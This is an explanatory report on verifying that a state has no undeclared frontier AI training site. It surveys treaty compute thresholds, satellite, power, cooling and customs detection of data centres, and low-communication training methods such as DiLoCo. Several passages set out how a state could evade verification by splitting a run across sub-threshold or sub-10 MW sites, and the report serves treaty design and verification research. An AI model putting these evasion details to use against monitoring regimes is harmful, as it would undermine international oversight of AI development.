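# Low-communication distributed training and the verification that a state has no undeclared frontier training site

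## What it means to verify that a state has no frontier training site

Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence would limit how much computing anyone may use to train a single AI model. Training sets a model's internal numbers, called weights, by running very large amounts of data through specialised AI chips. Frontier training means the largest runs, which produce the most capable models. Suppose a state with few AI chips and no factory that could make them joins such an agreement. Because it has little to regulate, the other parties require only a short declaration and perhaps an occasional visit. In return, they want assurance that nobody is secretly training a frontier model on its territory.

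Absence verification means gathering enough evidence to conclude that a state has no frontier training site. The obvious method is to look for a very large data centre, because frontier training has historically used thousands of chips in one. Since 2023, however, researchers have published training methods in which distant sites exchange data only rarely, so a developer who can use them may not need a single large data centre.

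### Checking a site and checking for none

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, use "verification" for any process by which states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. They call the party that must demonstrate compliance the Prover and the party that examines the evidence the Verifier. In some agreements, every state has both roles.

If the Prover has declared a site, the Verifier has a bounded task. The Verifier knows the address, can count the chips, and can ask what they have been used for. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one way of checking the answer. The Verifier takes a timestamped digital fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves the data centre, and the Prover must later show that the work it declared corresponds to that traffic. The paper explicitly leaves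 out the problem of preventing undeclared computing resources. This is a gap because even a perfect check on every declared data centre gives no information about an undeclared one.

The Prover has nothing it can show inspectors to prove that a site does not exist, so the small state may be honest and still unable to prove its claim. It can open any room the inspectors name, but an empty room rules out only that room, while the discovery of a single hidden site would disprove the claim. Harack and colleagues list this "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the basic challenges of verifying AI agreements.

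A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence that no site exists if it would have been likely to find one. For example, if the other parties initially think there is a 10 per cent chance that the state is hiding a site, an empty search that would have caught a real site 90 per cent of the time lowers that chance to about 1 per cent. If the search would have caught a real site only 30 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 7 per cent. Anything that makes sites harder to find therefore weakens the evidence from every search that finds nothing.

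Arms control offers a partial precedent. *Evidence of absence* (Podvig, Snyder and Wan, 2018) sets out a possible arrangement for verifying that a state has removed nuclear warheads from launchers, from military bases or from a whole territory. Those warheads once existed, whereas the small state claims never to have had a frontier training site, so there is no past inventory to check against.

### Chips, clusters and ways of spreading a run

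Laws and draft agreements measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. The EU AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". A run's training compute is the total number of FLOP it uses, which is different from a chip's speed, the number of FLOP the chip performs each second.

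Chips also work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) leaves less room for argument about this by counting either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total number of operations in the format the developer used, whichever is higher. The paper comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants a long halt to the most advanced AI development. The draft agreement also measures quantities of chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, set at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

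A site is one location with AI chips joined by fast local links. A cluster is a set of chips connected so that they can work on one job. A cluster usually sits inside a single site, and much of the regulation written so far is based on that assumption.

Distributed training breaks the link between a model and a single training site by splitting the work across several. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, asked policy writers to stop using the term interchangeably with decentralised training, in which many independent contributors supply the sites and no central body runs the process. In their examples, xAI trained Grok 3 in one place, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres under its own control (distributed), and many contributors trained INTELLECT-1 in many locations (decentralised). A government hiding a programme from treaty partners would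 most naturally work as OpenAI did, controlling every site itself. Anonymous volunteers pooling their machines over the internet are a separate problem, though the training methods overlap.

### The thresholds in law and in proposals

Two enacted laws impose duties on developers based on training compute. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). Its developer must then run safety evaluations and report serious incidents, among other duties. Legislators expected to adjust this initial threshold as algorithms and hardware improved (European Commission, *Recital 111*). California's SB 53 has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), it requires transparency and incident reporting and prohibits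 false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million.

Neither law requires a state to prove anything about its territory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the European, US federal and British approaches and found that all of them rely on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical way to confirm those figures or detect an undisclosed run. A 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, came closer to regulating sites. According to Ansari, it required reports from cloud providers that hosted clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 Gbit/s. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100 chips at 16-bit precision.

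Scher and colleagues propose a far stricter agreement, of the type for which verifying absence matters most. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any run above 10^23 FLOP that further trains an existing model. Other runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Parties would also have to place every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. The 10^24 FLOP limit is deliberately below what developers already use. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 existing models above it in mid-2025.

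The table converts these figures into the time that clusters of three sizes would need. It follows Scher and colleagues in assuming that chips compute in an 8-bit format and achieve half their top speed, which gives each H100 about 10^15 useful FLOP per second. It ignores the extra losses in large clusters, so the times in the right-hand columns are somewhat too short.

| Training compute | Where the figure applies | 16 H100s | 5,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
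|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Proposed agreement: monitoring begins | 7 days | 34 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | Proposed agreement: ban begins | 2 years | 2.3 days | 3 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | 20 years | 23 days | 28 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | California SB 53 | 200 years | 8 months | 12 days |

The 16-chip column shows why the registration threshold was set at 16 chips. Someone with an unregistered cluster just under the threshold could reach the monitored range of training compute in a week but would need two years to reach the banned range, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical enough. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely cross the threshold by accident. A lower threshold would be even harder to enforce.

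### Forbidden, and still hard to detect

All of that applies to one small cluster working alone. Fifty of them, if they could pool their work without loss, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks. Scher and colleagues anticipated this and defined the "covered chip cluster", which parties must register, to include clusters pooled in this way.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reproduces the original wording, in which the term covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as networked if they are "physically co-located", have "inter-node aggregate bandwidth" (the summed capacity of the links between separate machines) of more than 25 Gbit/s, or are "networked to perform workloads together".

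The drafters picked 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the connections inside AI clusters and faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. A household could not break the rule by accident, and a connection below the threshold was thought too slow to train a serious model. Based on the newer methods, Rahman thinks large-scale training could in theory manage with less than 100 Mbit/s, which is 1/250 of the threshold. The bandwidth clause would therefore do very little to stop a patient evader.

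The clause about performing workloads together still applies, so pooling small clusters is a violation even over a slow connection. The violation is hard to prove, however. An inspector on site can establish co-location and cable capacity, but whether the chips are working jointly with chips elsewhere depends on how they are being used. The same draft lets chips below the threshold stay outside declared facilities, provided that nobody networks them into a larger cluster, rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring, or uses them for prohibited training. A box of 16 H100s is therefore lawful or unlawful depending on its use, and nobody has to report that it exists.

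MIRI concedes of its own proposal that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable." An evader could secretly gather thousands of chips, keep each group below the reporting threshold, and deny that a group was part of anything larger if inspectors found it. Rahman adds that a regulator who finds one such node may be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger run. MIRI has since added a memory limit to the definition, which makes such evasion more expensive, but a small lawful cluster and a small unlawful one can still look the same from outside.

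### The two assumptions behind looking for sites

Site-based verification means looking for, registering and inspecting individual facilities. It assumes that a developer must concentrate frontier training at one or very few sites, and that such sites can be detected. Rahman treats these assumptions as a single premise, that frontier training needs "large, detectable computing clusters", and finds that many proposals for governing AI through computing power rely on it. It is better to consider the two assumptions separately, because either can be false while the other is true.

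Visibility is the more reliable of the two. Scher and colleagues think that sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because they use so much power and land, and that intelligence services could probably locate sites down to around 10,000.

Companies have concentrated training at single sites mostly because it is cheaper and more convenient. Chips that train one model have to share results constantly, and links inside a modern data centre carry 400 Gbit/s or more. A single site also simplifies repairs and lets chips share memory, so that a broken part does less damage to the run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns against inferring too much from what companies do. A company may avoid a method merely because it costs more, while a government prepared to spend billions on breaking an agreement could use it anyway.

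While both assumptions hold, it is easy to verify that a small state has no frontier training site. The other parties look for a very large site and, if they find none, can conclude that no frontier training is going on. If training no longer has to be concentrated, that conclusion doesn't follow even when every large site is visible, because the run could be spread across smaller sites.

In the standard illustration, from Scher and Thiergart, a training run needs 100,000 H100s. If it has to happen in one place, the Verifier only has to look for data centres of that size, which are probably detectable. If the operator can split it among 20 sites of 5,000 chips, the Verifier has to find and then watch sites a twentieth as large. Each would need about 6 megawatts, roughly the demand of 5,500 American homes, and would be smaller than the size that Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services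 to find reliably. Each would also have a twentieth of the computing capacity that triggered reporting under the revoked US order.

How much an evader gains by splitting training across sites depends on the compute threshold. According to the table, a single site of 5,000 H100s passes 10^24 FLOP in under three days, so under the strict proposal one such hidden site is already a serious breach and pooling adds little. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take the same site eight months, while all twenty sites working together with no loss of efficiency would take 12 days. Pooling mid-sized sites therefore matters most under an agreement that allows fairly large runs. Under a very low cap, an evader gains more from pooling clusters small enough to escape registration than from pooling mid-sized sites.

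The example was a thought experiment when Scher and Thiergart wrote it. They had made only a quick survey of the research, and their figure of 30 per cent for the extra cost of a split run over a concentrated one is a supposition, chosen to show that a determined state could afford it. Harack and colleagues likewise make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that training across many data centres will work with minimal loss, so that verification has to reach small data centres as well as large ones. Neither work shows that a run on this scale succeeds. The pessimistic assumption is still the sensible starting point for a treaty drafter, because if a search missed a run, whoever relied on the clean result would bear the consequences.

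Low-communication training makes it harder for the small state to show that it has no frontier training site. Its treaty partners can no longer rely only on satellite pictures showing no giant data centre, because they would also have to rule out twenty buildings of fairly ordinary size. But the state would also have had to get the chips, and 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion at the 2025 price, an unusual purchase for a country with no AI industry. Scher and Thiergart concluded that verifiers would do better to track chips from the factory onwards than to rely on finding secret data centres.

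## How a large training site is detected, and what escapes notice

Verifiers can search by satellite without anyone's permission, so they will look for buildings even if they also track chips. AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a training site needs a large power supply, cooling equipment and a building for both. Most of the site's outward signs weaken as its power demand falls.

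### Power demand by size

Nvidia rates its standard server of eight H100s at up to 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 130 MW for 100,000 H100s gives the same figure. The research group Epoch AI estimates data centre capacity from public evidence, and its *Methodology* adds 14 per cent for a site's other computing equipment, bringing the total to a little over 1.4 kW. Cooling and electrical losses multiply that by about 1.2 at the big cloud companies and 1.4 elsewhere. An H100 site therefore draws between 1.7 and 2.0 kW per chip at its peak.

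The figure for a real site is slightly lower. xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis has 200,000 AI chips and a published capacity of 300 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. That is 1.5 kW per chip, including cooling.

The table uses 1.4 kW per chip, plus cooling. Most of the comparisons come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which works out the size at which each detection method stops working.

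| H100s on site | Computing equipment | With cooling | Ordinary users with similar demand | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kW | 27–31 kW | A company's server room; about 25 American homes | Nothing distinctive |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 1.7–2.0 MW | A large hospital, hotel or cold store | Chillers like those on a hospital |
| 5,000 | 7 MW | 8.4–9.8 MW | A paper mill, chemical plant or university campus | Large cooling plant, near the limit of reliable detection |
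| 100,000 | 140 MW | 170–200 MW | A big cryptocurrency mine; over 150,000 American homes | Rows of cooling units and generators, and a substation |

Each 5,000-chip site in Scher and Thiergart's example would draw 8 to 10 MW with cooling included, rather than 6 MW.

Newer chips do more work per watt, so these figures overstate the power a future site would need. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts that site at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of computing equipment, or 1.2 kW each. (Epoch AI converts by 8-bit speed, which can change the count for chips other than the H100.) By late 2028, Epoch AI expects the site to have 904,000 on 395 MW, or 0.44 kW each. At that efficiency, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need less power than 5,000 actual H100s need now. A search that can find any site above a fixed power level will therefore miss more computing capacity each year.

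### Electricity

A data centre's power demand is high and nearly constant, while most commercial buildings use far more by day than by night. The electricity company can see this pattern in its meter readings, but an outsider needs the company or the government to hand over the records.

Even with the records, a 10 MW load isn't enough to identify an AI site. Smelters, chip factories and chemical plants also run around the clock, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, probably an undercount. At 1 MW the candidates include supermarkets and telephone exchanges, and at 100 kW there are millions in the United States. But a small state may have only a few dozen customers above 10 MW, and inspectors could visit every one, which would not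 be feasible at 100 kW.

Ansari points out that power readings cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study has measured how often power monitoring raises a false alarm.

Outsiders can see a large site's grid connection. The Federation of American Scientists' analyst identified three substations in images of Colossus. The local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 MW for one of them, and the analyst inferred about the same for a similar-looking substation next to it. The utility's later announcement matched that estimate. A utility does not meter power that a site generates itself, but at this scale the generators are visible. In April 2025 aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, where xAI had permits for 15.

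### Cooling equipment and heat

Analysts distinguish a data centre from a warehouse mainly by its cooling equipment. They identify the type of cooling unit in a satellite image, count the units, measure their fans and estimate the cooling capacity in megawatts. On one building at Google's Omaha site, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers gave almost exactly the same figure.

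Most estimates of a site's capacity are rough. Epoch AI expects its figures for computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time. It once calculated an impossible figure of 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin because its analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Cooling equipment is stronger evidence of a training site when few similar buildings have it. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, and it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a row of towers on a small building is unusual. A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers, which hospitals and hotels also use. A site of 100 fits in a 12-metre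 container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

Koopmanschap and Barten checked this reasoning against a computer program that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. They treat 10 MW, which they equate with 10,000 H100-equivalents, as the point below which detection becomes unreliable, and acknowledge that this threshold is based on a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites more reliably.

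Outdoor cooling fans are the usual sign of a large site, but Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious ones and can still hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

Thermal cameras add evidence of whether the machines inside are running. SynMax, which sells such monitoring, reported in *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* that a finished 50 MW building in Vineland was not operating, although its reported start date was October 2025. Thermal images do not show what the machines compute. SatVu (2025), a satellite operator, demonstrated its product with a 3.5-metre-resolution thermal image of a bitcoin-mining company's data centre in Texas.

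Closer sensors have a narrower use. Aircraft can photograph a building from the side and in centimetre detail, but the state can bar them from its airspace. Ground instruments can pick up vibration from compressors and fans, even when the machines are underground. However, someone has to place the instruments near the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion about a particular place but can't be used to search a whole country.

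### Construction and footprint

Construction is easier to see than the finished site's daily operation. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at 10 metres per pixel, show land clearing and new roofs. Identifying generators, substations and cooling towers takes images at about 50 centimetres per pixel, which anyone can buy. These cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so imaging a country of 50,000 square kilometres once would cost between $750,000 and more than $10 million. A treaty body could afford that every year, at least at the lower end.

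Images of the Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates, planned at 100 MW, contradict its builder's account of progress. The builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was still nearing completion in August. The analysts already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that such images work well for tracking construction but poorly for finding data centres from scratch. It confined its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings with no clear visual signature. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), verifiers would also struggle to find underwater sites and others with strong secrecy.

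### Water and deliveries

Water use can reveal only sites that cool by evaporation. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so a 10 MW site that relied on evaporation alone would use roughly 360 cubic metres a day, about as much as 2,400 people use at home at 150 litres each. The local water company would notice such a customer in a village but perhaps not in a city. Outsiders cannot read the company's meters and have to rely on permits and on seeing the cooling towers. These towers are only economic above 5 to 10 MW, so water use stops being a useful sign at about the size where the other signs become ambiguous.

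Customs records can in principle list deliveries as small as a single server. Exporting states hold those records, and suppliers of chips, chillers and other specialised parts keep their own, so verifiers can gather much of this evidence without entering the state they suspect. But the records capture only a fraction of the traffic. C4ADS (2026), an investigative non-profit, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that traders diverted to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, equivalent to roughly 450 H100s at $30,000 each, and C4ADS says this almost certainly understates the total. Epoch AI estimates in *Chip smuggling* that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025.

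Construction at a site does not show that its chips have arrived. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes construction at sites planned to hold that many chips. Nobody had confirmed that China had them, and two senior American officials thought the country held about 25,000.

### How much trackers have found

Epoch AI runs the most thorough public search. Its database covered 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By September 2026 it covered 44 per cent, across 86 sites, and on 3 December it covered 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Coverage roughly tripled because Epoch AI examined more places, not because satellites became three times better, so much of the capacity it had missed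 earlier could have been found at the time.

The 46 per cent does not measure the chance of finding a hidden site, because Epoch AI usually starts from a company announcement, a news story or a permit and then looks for the building. It found one group of Amazon data centres after reading that they were in Madison County, Mississippi, where analysts recognised a design they had seen in Indiana. A covert programme would not be announced and would probably have no honest permit. The other 54 per cent is not hidden either, since the database gives priority to large, recent sites, mostly in the United States, and does not yet include many sites below 100 MW.

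Studies of deliberate concealment are few and tentative. Rahman holds that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data centre from grid monitoring and satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that verifiers could not rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. They differ partly because they have different sizes in mind. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. This growth makes frontier-scale sites harder to hide, but it doesn't make a 10 MW site easier to detect.

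The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled covert projects under a proposed agreement between the United States and China. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises its estimate that the two governments could locate about 98.5 per cent of existing chips, partly because the giant sites are obvious and partly because chip makers have customer records. The remaining 1.5 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide would be about 300,000 chips, enough for sixty sites of 5,000. *Additional research for Plan A* calls the modelling the team's current best guess and says that team members had different intuitions and remain substantially uncertain.

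### Visible, registrable and useful

Discussions of hidden sites often confuse the size at which outsiders can see a site, the size at which its owner must register it, and the size at which it can contribute usefully to training. The visible size depends on physics and on the searcher's effort. On present public evidence it is around 10 MW, enough to power and cool 5,000 to 6,000 H100s, or 10,000 or more H100-equivalents of newer chips. Treaty drafters choose the registration threshold, and the strictest proposal sets it at 16 H100-equivalents. Lowering this threshold makes it illegal to conceal more sites but doesn't make them easier to find. The useful size depends on how much computing the agreement allows and on how well separate sites can work together.

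Under the strictest proposal, the owner of a site with 1,000 H100s would have to register it, but it could look like a hotel in satellite images. The site would reach 10^24 FLOP, the proposed threshold for a ban, in 12 days on its own, so satellites could miss a serious breach. It would take three years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

### What an empty search is worth

An empty search for small sites is hard to interpret because nobody knows how likely the search was to find one. Clymer's four misses are too few to establish the detection rate, since a program that caught half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about once in sixteen tries. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to a half. If the other parties initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the state was hiding one small site, an empty search would lower that to between 5 and 10 per cent. The program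 has found every site above 10 MW so far, but that does not show how well it would detect a site whose owner had disguised it.

Splitting a run across sites gives searchers more chances to find one. If each of twenty sites had an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be 64 per cent. The real chance is probably lower, because the misses are unlikely to be independent. One operator would probably build all twenty sites to the same design, so if one escapes notice because its chillers look like a hotel's, the others will too.

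The chance of discovery also grows the longer a site operates, as Rahman notes. If twenty sites can pool their work without loss, they finish a run in a twentieth of the time one site would need, and the total months of operation across all sites stay the same. So if each site ran the same risk per month, splitting the run would finish it sooner at no extra risk from operation. But the operator would have to build or convert twenty sites instead of one, and building work is the activity that satellites show best.

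Verifiers could measure part of this uncertainty by having searchers examine a region containing data centres they have not been told about, and counting how many they find at each size. These trials would give a measured miss rate for ordinary sites, but testing detection of disguised sites would first require someone to build convincing disguises.

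## Training at separate sites with rare synchronisation

Twenty sites that are each too small for satellites to find reliably threaten an agreement only if they can all train the same model. Ordinary training methods can't do this over normal long-distance connections, because the chips exchange an enormous amount of data at every step. Researchers have cut this traffic by letting each site train alone for a while before it combines its results with the others'. A run split in this way makes less progress per unit of computing than a run on a single cluster, and the larger this loss is, the less an evader gains from splitting.

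### Data-parallel training

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. The loss measures its average error. In data-parallel training, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and repeat the same cycle:

1. Each group takes its own share of a batch of text and computes the loss on it.
2. From the loss, each group computes a gradient, which gives for every weight how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly.
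3. The groups send each other their gradients and average them.
4. Each group uses the average to move every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

The copies start the cycle identical and all make the same change, so they are still identical at the end. The result is the same as if one machine had processed the whole batch.

Exchanging the gradients requires fast links. A gradient contains one number for every weight, so it is as large as the model, and no group can start the next step until the exchange is over. Data centres make this exchange fast enough by using thousands of fast links at once.

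Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates the communication time for training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, over a home internet connection that uploads 60 Mbit/s. At 32 bits per number, the model's gradient comes to 21 trillion bits. At each step, a site has to transfer about that much each way, which takes 8 days. Training took about 235,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years.

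### Local SGD

The simplest remedy is to exchange results less often. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the most basic training rule: multiply the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtract the result from the weights. In local SGD, each site applies this rule to its own copy of the model, called a replica, and the sites average their weights only once every H steps. For replica m, one of these inner steps is

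θₘ ← θₘ − γgₘ

where θₘ stands for the replica's weights, gₘ for the gradient it has just computed on its own data, and γ for the learning rate. The arrow means "replace with". After H inner steps, all M replicas replace their weights with the average, (1/M) Σ θₘ, where Σ means the sum over all replicas. If H is 1, local SGD is identical to data-parallel training.

Stich (2018) proved in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* that on some problems M replicas can skip most exchanges and still learn M times as fast as one. Ignoring constant factors, H, the number of steps between exchanges, can be as large as the square root of T/(Mb), where T is the total number of steps and b is the number of training examples each replica uses per step. Four replicas that each use one example per step for a million steps could therefore exchange results once every 500 steps. With 1,000 examples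 per step, which is closer to how developers train language models, the replicas would need to exchange results about every 16 steps.

The proof also covers only convex problems, in which the loss is shaped like a single bowl. A language model's loss is not convex, so researchers had to find out by experiment how large H could be.

### DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted the idea to language models in *DiLoCo* (2023). They replaced plain SGD in the inner steps with AdamW, a standard rule that adjusts the step size for each weight according to its recent gradients. They also treated the average change across replicas as a kind of gradient and gave it to a second rule, the outer optimiser, instead of using the average of the replicas as the new model.

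A round starts with every site holding the same shared weights, θ. Each site takes H inner steps on its own data and ends with weights θₘ. It then computes its pseudo-gradient, which is the difference between the two:

Δₘ = θ − θₘ

The sites exchange these and average them:

Δ = (1/M) Σ Δₘ

The outer optimiser then updates a running record of past rounds, v, and uses it to set the new shared weights:

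v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

Here η is the outer learning rate, and μ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the old record that carries over. This rule is called Nesterov momentum. Every site then receives the new θ, and the next round begins.

Suppose the model had one weight, initially 1.00, and two sites trained it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. With η at 1 and μ at 0, the new weight would be 0.92, the plain average of the two results. With the values that Douillard and colleagues chose, η at 0.7 and μ at 0.9, the first round gives 0.894, which is further from the starting value than either site's result. Momentum speeds up changes that continue in the same direction over successive rounds. In their tests, plain averaging did much worse.

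### What rare synchronisation saves

A pseudo-gradient is as large as a gradient, so each exchange takes as long as before, but the number of exchanges and the total traffic both fall by a factor of H. The table shows the total time spent on exchanges when Epoch AI's arithmetic for the 671-billion-weight model is applied to faster connections and longer intervals.

| Connection at each site | Every step | H = 100 | H = 500 |
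|---|---|---|---|
| 60 Mbit/s | 5,300 years | 53 years | 11 years |
| 1 Gbit/s | 320 years | 3 years | 8 months |
| 25 Gbit/s | 13 years | 47 days | 9 days |

The last row is the bandwidth limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. At that speed, ordinary data-parallel training of such a model would be far too slow, but with H at 100 the exchanges would take less than seven weeks. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated the same model to find the connection speed at which the chips would spend half their time computing. Data-parallel training needed 324 Gbit/s, and DiLoCo with H at 100 needed 4.3 Gbit/s.

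They also derived a rule of thumb from the communication times. If H is at least the ratio of the connection speed within a site to the speed between sites, exchanges between sites take up no more than half of all communication time. With 400 Gbit/s within sites and 10 Gbit/s between them, H must be at least 40.

Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) tested the method over real connections in *OpenDiLoCo*, training a model of 1.1 billion weights on four groups of eight H100s in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware. Measured connection speeds ranged from 127 to 935 Mbit/s. The groups trained for about 67 minutes at a time and then took about 5 minutes to exchange their results, so the exchanges took up 6.9 per cent of the running time. A model several hundred times larger would take several hundred times as long to exchange over the same connections.

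### Why replicas drift apart

Between exchanges, each replica trains on different text, so it takes different steps. It also computes each new gradient at its own weights instead of the shared ones, so early differences affect later steps.

Stich proved that this drift, measured as the average squared distance between a replica and the mean of all replicas, is at most 4γ²G²H², where G is a limit on the size of the gradients. The distance itself can grow in proportion to H, as it would if each replica kept moving in its own direction. If the differences between replicas are mostly random noise, the distance grows only with the square root of H. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) derives this slower growth for a simplified version of the method.

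The measurements fit a square-root law in H well. With eight replicas of a 1.5-billion-weight model, the average distance from the mean peaked at 65.5 when H was 100, 148 when H was 500 and 204 when H was 1,000. Scaling up the first figure in proportion to the square root of H gives 146 and 207 for the other two.

Averaging the replicas' weights makes them identical again, but the averaged model can perform worse than the individual replicas. For example, two replicas may learn to handle the same kind of sentence by changing different weights. Each change works in combination with the rest of that replica's weights. The average contains half of each change, and the two halves may not work as well together.

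Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, compare this to the interference that occurs when separately fine-tuned models are merged. The interference gets worse with more models and longer separate training. They traced much of the damage in DiLoCo to a few directions of change that dominate the averaged pseudo-gradient. Their method, IsoLoCo, gives all directions equal strength, and with eight replicas of a 178-million-weight model it lowered the loss from 2.950 to 2.889. Weakening only the dominant directions lowered it to 2.894, while strengthening only the weak ones lowered it to 2.931.

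Averaging also helps by cancelling random noise. Douillard and colleagues found that the replicas' pseudo-gradients were more similar when H was larger. They suspect that over many steps the replicas move in broadly the same direction, so the average keeps mostly real progress.

### The first measurements

Douillard and colleagues tested models of 60 to 400 million weights. In the main experiment, eight replicas of a 150-million-weight model took 500 inner steps per round, starting from a partly trained model. They reported perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, against 15.30 for data-parallel training with the same data and computation. Perplexity rose by only 2.9 per cent when they increased H from 50 to 1,000.

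This result made it look as if DiLoCo could communicate less with no loss in model quality, or even a gain. But the data-parallel run used a batch eight times the normal size, and Charles and colleagues later found that data-parallel training gets worse quickly as batches grow. A run that used the same amount of computing for eight times as many sequential updates, with normal-sized batches, reached 14.72. Douillard and colleagues acknowledged that DiLoCo used computing and data less efficiently than that run.

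The experiments also included runs with up to 64 replicas. Each replica did a fixed amount of work, so 64 replicas used eight times as much computing as eight. When all replicas had similar data, going from eight to 64 improved perplexity only from 15.08 to 14.95.

Jaghouar and colleagues at the decentralised-training company Prime Intellect repeated the main experiment from scratch, and the finding held up. Eight replicas with H at 500 finished at 13.73, against 13.68 for data-parallel training. However, DiLoCo learned more slowly at first and caught up only at the end of 88,000 steps, so a run half as long was significantly worse with eight replicas.

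The larger model, with 1.1 billion weights, also did less well. With four replicas, its perplexity was 10.76 at H = 125 and 11.14 at H = 500, against 10.52 for data-parallel training. The researchers think this may be because the run used larger batches and fewer steps, so the replicas processed four times as much text between exchanges.

### How the cost changes with model size

Charles and colleagues at Google did the most systematic work on this. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, with one, two, four and eight replicas. H was 30, and they searched for the best settings in every case. They used the results to predict good settings for models of 4 and 10 billion weights, which they trained with up to four replicas. Every comparison used the same amount of text and computing for DiLoCo as for data-parallel training.

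They report differences in loss, but a treaty drafter needs to know how much compute is wasted. Their scaling law, a formula fitted to the results, converts one to the other. Under data-parallel training, the loss fell in proportion to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of weights. They trained each model on 20 tokens per weight, so training compute rose with the square of N, and the loss fell in proportion to compute^−0.048. An extra 1 per cent of loss is therefore equivalent to wasting nearly a fifth of the compute.

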